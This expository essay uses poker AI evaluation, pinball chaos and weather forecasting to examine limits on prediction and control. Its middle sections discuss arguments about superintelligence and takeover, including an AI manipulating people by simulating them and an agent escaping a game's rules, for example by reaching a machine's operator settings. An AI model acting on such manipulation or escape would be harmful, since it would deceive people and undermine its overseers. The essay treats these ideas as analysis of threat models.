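| Libratus against four professionals | 120,000 | 14.7 big blinds | about 4 (implied) | paired deals |
| One Pluribus with five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 | AIVAT |
| Five copies of Pluribus with one professional | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 | AIVAT |

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. In the first experiment, a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning gave a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that it was losing, would have given about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The second experiment adds some support, but it tested Pluribus against only two people.

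### Taking luck out of the score

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues developed, corrects the score after each hand. The player above had a 70 per cent chance of winning 10 big blinds and a 30 per cent chance of losing 10, so her position was worth 4 before the last card. AIVAT subtracts the lucky gain of 6 if the card helps her and adds back the unlucky loss of 14 if it hurts her, so her corrected score is 4 in both cases.

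The corrections average zero, since 0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × 14 = 0, so they do not favour either side. In real hands, AIVAT has to estimate what each position is worth. Poor estimates remove less of the luck but do not bias the result.

The same arithmetic works for a program's random choices if the researchers know its strategy. If a program bluffs one time in three and happens to bluff when the opponent is about to fold, AIVAT subtracts that luck too. It also averages over the other private cards the program could have held, because the opponent cannot see them and would have acted the same way. Together, these corrections can reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten.

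AIVAT, the method used to reduce the effect of luck on the measured results of the poker AI Pluribus, cannot correct for the opponents' random choices because nobody knows their exact strategies. Brown and Sandholm could therefore estimate Pluribus's win rate but could not reliably rank the professionals who played against it.

### Language models that won while playing worse

Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to test general-purpose language models at heads-up poker in March 2026. Each model played 5,000 hands, without calculators or other tools, against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium. The researchers work for the company that makes the program. The results below are in big blinds per 100 hands, and the last column gives the standard error of the corrected result.

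| Player | Chips won | Corrected for luck | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Simple program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |

All 15 versions of the language models had losing results after the correction, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished with more chips than they started with. A prediction that the stronger program would come out ahead in every match would have been wrong about those two.

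The detailed results show where GPT-5.4's luck against GTO Wizard AI came from. GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over the private cards its opponent could have held reduces this to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards turns this into a loss of 4.1, and subtracting another 13.8 for the opponent's random choices increases the loss to 17.8.

The models sometimes misread their own cards. GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards were of the same suit in about 2 per cent of hands. The models also randomised too little. After an opening bet, GPT-5.3 raised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others, so an observant opponent could tell when it had a strong hand. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so the test does not fully measure how much a model could lose by being this predictable.

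Other tests have used far fewer hands. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played only 100 hands against another poker program, Slumbot. GPT-5-mini won 2.4 big blinds per hand, while the larger GPT-5 lost 0.7. Winning 2.4 per hand is nearly fifty times the rate of a strong professional, so most of that was probably luck. *Poker Arena* has a more informative design, with 50 sessions of 1,000 hands for seven models. On the figures in the example above, a strong professional would finish ahead in only about 56 per cent of 1,000-hand sessions.

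The March results may also understate what language models can do with help. *PokerSkill* (2026) claims that the models can play at expert level without further training or a program that calculates equilibria.

### Goals with one attempt

AIVAT gives a better estimate of who played well, but it does not change who won the chips. Someone who knows that a player has exactly a 70 per cent chance of winning a hand, and predicts that she will win it, will still be wrong three times in ten, and more data about her skill would not help. If she only wants to make money over a career, losing single hands matters little, and a forecast that she will succeed can be nearly certain. But a candidate in an election or a company bidding for the only contract of its kind has no later chances to make up for bad luck.

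Many attempts help only if the agent can continue after a failure. In the Libratus match, both players began every hand with $20,000 in chips, so no single loss could end the contest. Someone who stakes everything she owns on each of ten bets has to win them all, just as the chess engine needed ten straight wins. Even with a 70 per cent chance of winning each bet, she has only about a 3 per cent chance of avoiding ruin.

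An agent that fails at most of its attempts can still be likely to succeed overall if each failure does little harm and one success is enough. For example, an agent that succeeds one time in five has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many attempts the agent gets and how much harm a failure does, as well as how skilled the agent is.

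### What safety costs

An agent can sometimes reduce its dependence on luck by dividing one large risk into many small ones. Suppose a player has 10 chips, wants 20, and wins each even-money bet with probability 0.55. If she bets all 10 at once, she reaches her goal 55 per cent of the time. If she bets one chip at a time until she has either 20 or none, her chance is

1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)¹⁰) ≈ 88%

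The safer route takes about 76 bets on average instead of one, so she may not be able to use it if she has a deadline or her opponent will leave the table soon.

Playing more safely can also lower a player's expected winnings. Suppose a cautious style reduces the first player's edge from 5 big blinds per 100 hands to 4, and the standard deviation from 100 to 60. Over 10,000 hands, her chance of being ahead rises from 69 to 75 per cent, but her expected winnings fall from 500 big blinds to 400. The better style depends on whether she wants to finish ahead or win as much as possible.

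Ferguson may have made a trade of this kind against Pluribus. He lost 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands, and Elias lost 4.0. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson's habit of folding in difficult, unfamiliar situations may have helped, but they also mention luck and skill. With standard errors of 2.0 and 2.2, the difference between their losses could easily be chance.

Extreme caution guarantees a loss. The program in the table above that folds every hand risks only its forced bets. It loses about 65 big blinds per 100 hands with very little variation, which is still a smaller loss than GPT-4's.

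A weaker player has the opposite incentive. If the player with 10 chips wins each bet with probability 0.45, she has a 45 per cent chance of reaching 20 by betting everything at once, but only a 12 per cent chance by betting one chip at a time. So a forecaster should expect a sensible underdog to look for large gambles, which make the favourite's success less certain. In poker the favourite can usually decline these gambles by folding. Provost and colleagues also tested a program that bet all its chips every time. It lost 381 big blinds per 100 hands, presumably because GTO Wizard AI folded its weak hands and called with its strong ones.

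## Pinball and the limits of prediction

No player, however intelligent, can predict a pinball's path beyond a small number of bounces. The ball bounces off fixed obstacles and follows known laws of motion, with nothing like the shuffled deck that keeps poker players from predicting the next card. But pinball is a chaotic system, which means that small differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

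In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how small that number is. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, to show that chaos limits what any intelligence, however great, can do.

### Three disks and a ball

Heninger ignores most of the board and considers three disks near the top. The disks have radius R and form an equilateral triangle, with a gap of length L between any two. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player launches the ball among the disks and wants it to stay there as long as possible. The online textbook ChaosBook introduces chaos with the same simplified game, in which the ball is a single point.

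Suppose the ball is heading for a disk, slightly off centre. Let b be the distance by which its path would miss the disk's centre if the disk were not in the way. Then

b = R sin θ

where θ is the angle between the ball's path and the line from the disk's centre to the point of impact. The ball leaves at the same angle on the other side of that line, so its new path makes an angle of 2θ with its old one. A ball that hits the disk dead centre goes straight back.

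Now imagine a second ball travelling parallel to the first, a tiny distance db to one side. It hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the angle differs by dθ. The formula above gives

db = R cos θ dθ, so dθ = db / (R cos θ) ≥ db / R

because cos θ is never more than 1. The two balls leave in directions that differ by 2dθ and travel at least L before they reach the next disk. By then the distance between them is at least

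2L dθ ≥ (2L/R) db

Each bounce therefore multiplies the distance by at least 2L/R, so after N bounces it is at least (2L/R)ᴺ times the initial distance. Heninger uses R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, which makes the multiplier 5.

The second ball represents the forecaster's error. If she can locate the ball only to within db, she can't tell which of the two paths it is on. Suppose her error at the start is the diameter of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m:

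| Bounces | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 11 | 5 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After ten bounces she still knows the ball's position to within a millimetre. Two bounces later the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so if one of the two balls hits a disk dead centre, the other misses it.

Twelve bounces is a generous estimate of how far ahead a forecaster can predict, because Heninger leaves out errors in the ball's speed and direction and counts only the distance that the bounce adds, not the distance already there. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, make a similar calculation for colliding balls with a multiplier of 1 + 2L/R. This would be 6 for Heninger's disks, and the error would then exceed the radius after 11 bounces. A ball can by luck bounce many more times before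 it escapes, but nobody can aim it to do so.

The game is chaotic because errors grow and because paths that have separated can come close together and separate again. ChaosBook explains that with only one or two disks, the two paths would separate and never meet again. With three disks, the ball can go from each disk to either of the other two, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences of disks over 12 bounces, and a forecaster who has lost track of the ball has thousands to choose from.

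### Better instruments and more thinking

The forecaster could buy a better camera. The next table shows how long her forecast lasts before its error exceeds 2 cm, the radius of a disk.

| Error at the start | Forecast lost after |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 bounces |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 7 bounces |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 11 bounces |

The measurement in each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, which adds log 1000 / log 5, or about 4.3, bounces to the forecast, however precise her measurement already was. To extend a forecast from 6 bounces to 12, she needs to measure 5⁶ = 15,625 times more precisely. To double it again to 24, she needs to measure another 5¹², or about 244 million, times more precisely.

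Thinking harder helps the forecaster even less. The path is a geometry problem that a patient person could solve with a ruler and compass, so once she has calculated it correctly, she has nothing left to work out. She still lacks the next digit of the starting position, and reasoning cannot supply a digit that her instrument didn't measure. In chess, by contrast, both players can see the whole position, so the stronger player can benefit from reasoning better about the same information.

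Quantum mechanics limits how small the error can be. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely we know the ball's position, the less precisely we can know its velocity, and an error in velocity also ruins the forecast. Heninger puts the minimum error at about the size of an atom, which is probably too high for an object as heavy as a pinball. Albrecht and Phillips calculate a minimum combined error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m for a billiard ball, some two million times smaller than an atom. With that minimum and Heninger's multiplier of 5, the forecast would last about 21 bounces. In practice it would probably fail sooner, because the disks are made of atoms that vibrate with heat, and at that scale the disks are not smooth circles.

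The exact floor makes little difference to the argument, because any error above zero grows exponentially. Balls on a billiard table travel much further between collisions, so each collision multiplies the error by more. Albrecht and Phillips find that quantum uncertainty alone makes a game of billiards unpredictable after about 8 collisions, and fairground bumper cars after 25. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) gives a figure of 16 collisions for a billiard ball whose position is uncertain by only the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ m.

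A full quantum calculation would not make the ball's path predictable either. It would describe the ball as a wave packet, which spreads at each bounce at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. After about a dozen bounces, the calculation would give some probability of finding the ball almost anywhere on the board.

### How experts score highly

Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, the small bats at the bottom of the board, then aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball to the flippers. They score mostly this way and try to keep the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Heninger finds this pretty boring to watch. Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and he guesses that the designers are trying to bring the chaos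 back.

Catching the ball also removes the accumulated error, because the player can see where the ball has come to rest. She then has to predict only one shot up a ramp instead of 12 bounces.

A simple model shows how much skill can then matter. Suppose each shot at the ramp succeeds with probability p, and the player loses the ball on her first miss. On average she makes p/(1 − p) successful shots, which is 9 if p is 90 per cent, 99 if p is 99 per cent and 999 if p is 99.9 per cent. If a 90 per cent player and a 99 per cent player play one ball each, the better player scores more about 91 per cent of the time. Her exact score is still very hard to guess, because she has about a 10 per cent chance of making fewer than 10 successful shots and about a 13 per cent chance of making at least 200.

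Heninger's derivation supports only the claim that nobody can predict the path of a ball that nobody touches. The score is partly predictable. In the model, a forecaster can't predict the exact score but can say what the average will be and who will probably do better. Skill also matters, as the professionals' games show.

Heninger says that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, so chaos limits how skilled a player can be. He doesn't say that skill is useless. In a long comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the LessWrong copy of his article, a critic objects that he derives this limit from a system with no player. The critic asks whether a result of 120 bounces instead of 12 would have proved that skill has no limit. If not, the number has no bearing on the conclusion. A later reviewer on the same page accepts the mathematics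 but rejects the inference, and quotes the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can keep a ball in play for days until fatigue stops them. Neither of them cites a record of such a game, but the objection would stand even if professionals could only play for a few hours.

The critics are right about pinball as people play it, where the goal is to score points and there is a ramp. Heninger would be right about a contest where the player launches the ball once and wins only if it bounces among the disks at least 30 times. No player could do this reliably, however intelligent, because within the first dozen or so bounces the result stops depending on anything she could have controlled. Anyone who predicted that the stronger player would succeed would wrongly assume that her actions, not chance, decide the result. So a forecaster needs to know whether the agent can reach its goal without relying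 on a long stretch of chaotic motion.

She also needs to know what counts as playing. The critic lists ways to get a high score without predicting the ball, such as moving it with a magnet, opening the back of the machine to reach the operator's settings, or photographing somebody else's score. As with the program that escapes from tic-tac-toe, the limit applies only to an agent that stays within the game.

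### Low ceilings

Heninger used pinball to introduce a broader argument about how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, define a superintelligence as something with unlimited thinking power that must still obey the laws of physics. They use "headroom" for the distance between human ability and the best ability possible. A task has little headroom if people already do it almost perfectly, or if it has what they call a low ceiling, meaning it is so hard that nothing could do it well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives tic-tac-toe as a task that people have mastered, chess as one with plenty of headroom, and planning a pinball's path over many bounces as one with a low ceiling.

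Heninger and Johnson argue that nobody ever knows the exact positions of objects, and that in a chaotic system approximate positions do not give even an approximate forecast for long. They are responding to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore predict the entire future with certainty.

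A forecaster may still be able to predict a chaotic system's statistics, such as the fraction of randomly launched balls that will still be among the disks after five bounces. ChaosBook describes this change of aim, from following single paths to calculating averages over all of them. But the averages are not always predictable either. In some systems the statistics drift chaotically, and in others they depend on exactly how the system started.

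### Long-term plans

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use a similar idea to argue that extra intelligence matters less over long horizons. They claim only that small differences can have large effects in companies and countries, not that these are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. The best possible forecast gets worse as a forecaster looks further ahead, until even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb.

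Suppose two forecasters are predicting the path of a pinball. One can measure the ball's position to a millimetre and the other to the width of an atom. Both can predict roughly where it will be after one bounce, but neither can after fifteen. From about two bounces to eleven, the second forecaster has a decisive advantage. Barak and Edelman think that intelligence has a similar "sweet spot", which includes engineering, medicine and law but not running a large company for ten years. They expect that a firm run entirely by AI would have little, if any, advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

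The evidence comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. The table shows the average scores of men who later entered various occupations, and how many standard deviations each average was above the average for all recruits.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
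| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean, but leaders do not come from that group.

This is weak support for such a broad claim. The heads of large companies score almost the same as lawyers and well above the heads of small companies, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence mattered less in the jobs with the longest plans. Voters and boards also choose leaders for qualities other than intelligence. AI Impacts points out that the data would look the same if chief executives needed both charm and intelligence and few people had a lot of both. Differences between Swedish recruits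 may also be a poor guide to an agent that differs from all of them much more than they differ from each other.

AI Impacts is sympathetic to arguments from chaos but also rejects part of the reasoning. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is difficult, so the best possible performance need not require less skill over long horizons, although each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between people with AI tools and a superintelligence may be smaller than expected, but that nothing in the essay shows it is close to zero.

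One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay disputed how they classify jobs, arguing that scientists also pursue plans that take decades to succeed, such as Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Grigori Perelman eventually completed the programme. Another reader objected that an AI system needs to find only one long-term plan that gives it a large advantage, so arguing that most such plans fail isn't enough.

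### Predicting and manipulating people

Chaos would matter most to the argument about superintelligence if it made people unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others. It is not yet known whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. AI Impacts estimates that where neurons are chaotic, their behavior can usually be predicted less than a second ahead. Even a perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original's chaotic behavior.

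This rules out manipulating somebody by simulating them, trying thousands of sentences on the simulation, and saying whichever one works. It also undermines stories in which an AI plans to cause a catastrophe with a single remark. In these stories, the remark changes the listener's tone of voice, which affects the next person the listener meets, and so on through a long chain of events. Such a plan would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain.

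But manipulation seldom requires that kind of forecast. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's article, observes that many people are already very good at manipulating others without being superintelligent. A fraudster who emails a million strangers does not need to know which of them will reply. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour is predictable because the relevant parts of the brain are not chaotic or have stable statistics, and that people predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other's place. It had not looked at the most effective brainwashing people have done to each other, which it names as an obvious check.

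Another commenter suggests a more modest benefit. If chaos in the mind forces a manipulator to keep renewing their influence, a person might recover by going somewhere the manipulator cannot reach.

Barak and Edelman are sceptical for a different reason. They remark that anyone who has tried to persuade a dog to give up a bone knows how little an advantage in intelligence can achieve, though many owners succeed by offering the dog something better. On a podcast by the digital rights group EFF, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubted that any magic piece of text could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. He gave this kind of limit on performance as one of two reasons for expecting that AI will not become much better than human professionals at the vast majority of tasks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues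 that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will. Part of this dispute may be about what to measure, since an AI system could change far more minds than a professional persuader does without having any text that works on everybody.

### The distance between people and a stronger agent

People achieve ambitious goals even though their surroundings are unpredictable. The engineers who sent astronauts to the Moon faced a world just as chaotic as the one a superintelligence would face, and they succeeded by relying on the parts of it that they could predict and building equipment that tolerated the rest. Anyone who argues that chaos would stop a superintelligence therefore has to explain why it did not stop those engineers.

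Heninger and Johnson claim only that some tasks have little headroom, and write that many others undoubtedly have ample headroom. A broader possible explanation is that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure, leaving only chaos for a more intelligent agent, but this would be hard to reconcile with the expectation that human science and technology will continue to advance.

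A commenter on their article complains that it conflates two questions, whether a superintelligence would know everything and whether it would be far ahead of people. The commenter imagines an AI that can do the work of ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed. This AI could not predict a pinball's path through 30 bounces any better than Heninger can, but it would still be enormously more capable than humanity.

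The stronger side in a contest only has to beat its opponents, even if physics limits how well anyone can play. A reader of the pinball article describes a machine that plays only as well as the best human but never gets tired, distracted or ill, and says it would win almost every competition. A low limit on how well anyone can play does narrow the gap between two players if both are close to it and the contest tests no other skill. With only the three disks, an ordinary person and a superintelligence would do about equally well if they had the same excellent camera. On a full pinball table, the superintelligence could use the ramp, and its advantage would depend on how accurately it could shoot.

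## Forecasting and steering the weather

Like pinball, the weather is chaotic, but nobody can stop it and start again from rest, as a pinball player can by catching the ball. Meteorologists have had to find out how far ahead they can predict it while it keeps moving. An agent has better prospects of steering the weather than of predicting it far ahead.

### The two-week limit

Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who discovered the "butterfly effect", argued in 1969 that small errors make detailed weather forecasts useless after about two weeks. Air movements range from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres wide, and errors grow fastest on the smallest scales. An error about one cloud soon spoils the forecast for nearby clouds, then for the storm around them, and after some days for a whole continent.

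Better measurements extend the forecast, but each improvement adds less time than the one before. Suppose, with invented figures, that knowing the large weather systems gives a forecast of 8 days, measuring the next smaller scale adds 4 days, and further refinements add 2 days, 1 day and so on. The total never reaches 16 days, however fine the measurements become. In pinball, by contrast, every thousandfold improvement in the camera adds the same 4.3 bounces.

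The two-week figure is slightly older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, so they would grow about sevenfold in two weeks. Lorenz's own 1969 model left out some of the processes that strengthen and weaken storms, a criticism he later acknowledged. More complete models have changed the limit only a little. In some, two almost identical simulated atmospheres lose all resemblance after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

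Real forecasts fall short of that. Heninger and Johnson say large weather simulations are useful for about 10 days, after which the historical average for the place predicts the weather better. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would extend the range in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

### Forecasts by neural networks

Conventional forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of physics. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report that neural networks trained on about forty years of weather data now beat the best of these programs on many common measures and need far less computing.

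Neural networks have not clearly extended the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. Forecasters often score a forecast by its anomaly correlation, which measures how well the predicted departures from normal weather match the real ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and 0.6 is the usual threshold for a useful one. A network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather did so for 9.3 days. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine leading networks for a simulated year each. Such networks do very well up to about 15 days, but beyond that their forecasts often become numerically unstable, drift away from realistic values or fail to reproduce the seasons.

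*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks have recently begun to rival physics-based models about a month ahead. These forecasts are consistent with the two-week limit because they give probabilities, such as a higher than usual chance of a wet week, without specifying which day it will rain. Beucler and colleagues add that the networks still depend on physics-based models for training data and usually for starting states, and that they can do worse than those models on record-breaking extremes.

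The networks also lack the fast error growth that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh and colleagues started forecasts from almost identical states and watched them diverge. In physics-based models, the tiniest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the networks, differences grew slowly and at the same rate however small they were.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks given everything. The first group seems to have learned the average effect of the fast variables without picking up the errors that grow in them. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that advances a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days,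 while the version that advances an hour at a time does so for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may occur simply because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and can make a new error at each one.

Forecasts from a network that doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect are questionable evidence about whether that effect limits forecasts of the real atmosphere. This matters for the boldest recent claim about the limit.

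### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether a better starting state would keep forecasts accurate for longer. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, and ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather. For each date, they ran a forecast from the ERA5 state, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first matching two days of weather and then longer stretches.

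They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. Ten days ahead, the average error fell by 86 per cent, and the smallest improvement was 77 per cent. For 61 of the dates, they matched up to 32 days of weather, and those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days.

This is about three times the range of an ordinary forecast, but the method only works if the weather being forecast is already known. Similarly, a forecaster who has watched a pinball's path could pick, from the starting positions within her measurement error, one that reproduces that path, but she could not have picked it before the launch.

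Little of the improvement appears to be available in advance. When Vonich and Hakim averaged their corrections over all 732 cases and added the average to the ordinary starting states, the error fell by only 1 to 2 per cent. Most of each correction was specific to its date, and the corrections for temperature and wind lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within about a day and a half. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find the corrected starting states in real time.

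On average, the corrections strengthen the tropical circulation, which balloon measurements suggest is too weak in ERA5, so some of the change probably improves the starting state. But the corrections may also compensate for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the corrected starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error four days ahead fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

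Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, followed this up on 36 dates from 2017. They kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast to fit the weather that followed each date. This reduced the average error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from changing the starting state. Fitting a separate adjustment for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87 per cent. When the later weather is known, changing either the starting state or the model can produce a good fit, so a good fit does not show which was wrong.

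They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both networks' forecasts. The table shows how much the resulting starting states reduced errors in one standard measure of large-scale weather.

| How they chose the starting state | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| To improve GraphCast only | 79% | 14% |
| To improve both networks | 31% | 21% |

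Much of the original gain was therefore specific to GraphCast. Even the 31 per cent may partly reflect faults that the networks share, since both learned from ERA5. Vonich and Hakim now say it is uncertain whether their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit. Their version of GraphCast also uses a coarse grid, so the result would apply only to large weather patterns, not to thunderstorms.

### Holding a chaotic system still

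An agent that cannot predict what state a system will be in a month from now may still control which state that is. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for doing this. A chaotic system has states, or repeating cycles of states, in which it would remain if nothing disturbed it. They are unstable, so the slightest disturbance drives the system away. The controller waits until the system comes close to one of these states or cycles, then keeps it there with small, frequent corrections.

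A single equation is enough to show how this works. At each step, a number x between 0 and 1 changes according to the rule

x → r·x(1 − x)

With r = 3.9, x changes chaotically. It stays the same only at a fixed point, where the rule returns the number it was given, so x = r·x(1 − x). Apart from zero, the only fixed point is x = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744.

Suppose x differs from the fixed point by a small amount d. After one step the difference is about (2 − r)d, which is −1.9d. The deviation has almost doubled and changed sides. Now suppose a controller can adjust r slightly before each step. Changing r by Δr adds x(1 − x)Δr to the next value, which is about 0.19Δr near the fixed point. Together,

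next deviation ≈ −1.9d + 0.19Δr

This is zero if Δr is about 10 times d. So if x is 0.01 too high, the controller raises r by 0.1, from 3.9 to 4.0, for one step. The table shows x with and without control.

| Step | x if r stays at 3.9 | x under control | r that the controller uses next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7536 | 0.7536 | 4.000 |
| 1 | 0.7242 | 0.7428 | 3.892 |
| 2 | 0.7790 | 0.7436 | 3.900 |
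| 3 | 0.6715 | 0.7436 | 3.900 |
| 4 | 0.8603 | 0.7436 | 3.900 |
| 5 | 0.4687 | 0.7436 | 3.900 |

The formula is only approximate, so the first correction leaves some of the deviation, but the second removes nearly all of the rest. If the controller can change r by no more than 0.1, she has to wait until x comes within about 0.01 of the fixed point. The chaos helps, because it sooner or later brings x close to almost every value in its range.

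This is feedback control, in which the controller repeatedly measures the state and corrects it instead of following one long-range plan. Measurement errors don't build up as they do in a forecast. If she misreads x by 0.001, her correction leaves x about 0.002 from the fixed point, and she then measures again.

An onlooker who knows that the controller is competent can predict that x will be close to 0.744 at step 1,000. Without control, she could not predict x that far ahead. Even with control, she cannot predict the adjustment the controller will make at that step, because it depends on small disturbances that have not happened yet. Likewise, in the airport example, she can predict the arrival but not the turns.

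### Control in simulated weather

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) applied the idea to a system of three equations that Lorenz published in 1963. The system's path looks like a butterfly, and its state circles in one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at times that are hard to predict. Miyoshi and Sun aimed to keep the state in one wing.

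One run of the equations stood in for nature. The control program received only noisy measurements of this run, one set every eight time steps. It used them to estimate the current state, then ran three forecasts, each about four circuits of a wing long, from slightly different starting points. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the program pushed the simulated nature slightly at each of the next seven steps. It worked out the direction of each push by comparing a forecast that crossed with one that did not.

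Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs of 8,000 steps for each setting and counted a run as successful only if the state never changed wings. The measurements had a typical error of 1.4, and without control the state moved about 0.96 per step.

| Size of each push | Success, measuring all three variables | Success, measuring only the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97.5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 100% |
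| 0.1 | 82.5% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 90% |

Pushes of 0.03 were enough, though far smaller than the measurement errors. Random pushes did not work. Larger pushes often made things worse, because a push about as big as the system's own movement in one step can do harm when the program applies it after a false alarm.

Oddly, the program succeeded more often with fewer measurements. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), which repeats the experiment with a different control method, suggests an explanation. Miyoshi and Sun's method needs some forecasts that cross and some that do not, but better measurements bring the three forecasts closer together, so they probably give less warning.

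Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2022), in *Control Simulation Experiments of Extreme Events with the Lorenz-96 Model*, moved on to a model with 40 variables, which represent the weather at points around a circle of latitude. They defined extreme events as the 200 highest peaks in 100 simulated years without control, an average of two a year. The program received measurements every six simulated hours, forecast between 2 and 14 days ahead, and applied small pushes whenever it predicted an extreme event. They report success rates close to 100 per cent in various settings. The rate depended on forecast length, the strength of the pushes, the number of places where the program could push, and how often it received measurements.

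Both systems are far simpler than the atmosphere. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) describes earlier experiments of this kind as work on toy models, and presents the first application of one such control method to a simulated tropical cyclone. The term "real atmosphere experiment" in *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) can mislead, because it refers to a computer simulation that starts from realistic conditions. Interventions as large as those that had worked in a simpler test sometimes made this simulation physically inconsistent, causing it to fail.

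### Attempts in the real atmosphere

People have tried to change real weather, but none of the experiments above did so. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) mentions Project Stormfury, in which aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to weaken them, and Japan's Moonshot programme, which is looking for ways to make heavy rain less intense by 2050.

Cloud seeding is the best-studied method of steering the weather. Aircraft or ground stations release particles on which water can condense or freeze. Miyoshi and Sun judge that it has had limited success in controlling weather and that its implications for dangerous storms are unclear, mainly because it works only where the air already holds more moisture than it can keep as vapour. A simulated controller can push any variable in the model in any direction, whereas an aircraft carrying silver iodide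 can only encourage a suitable cloud to rain.

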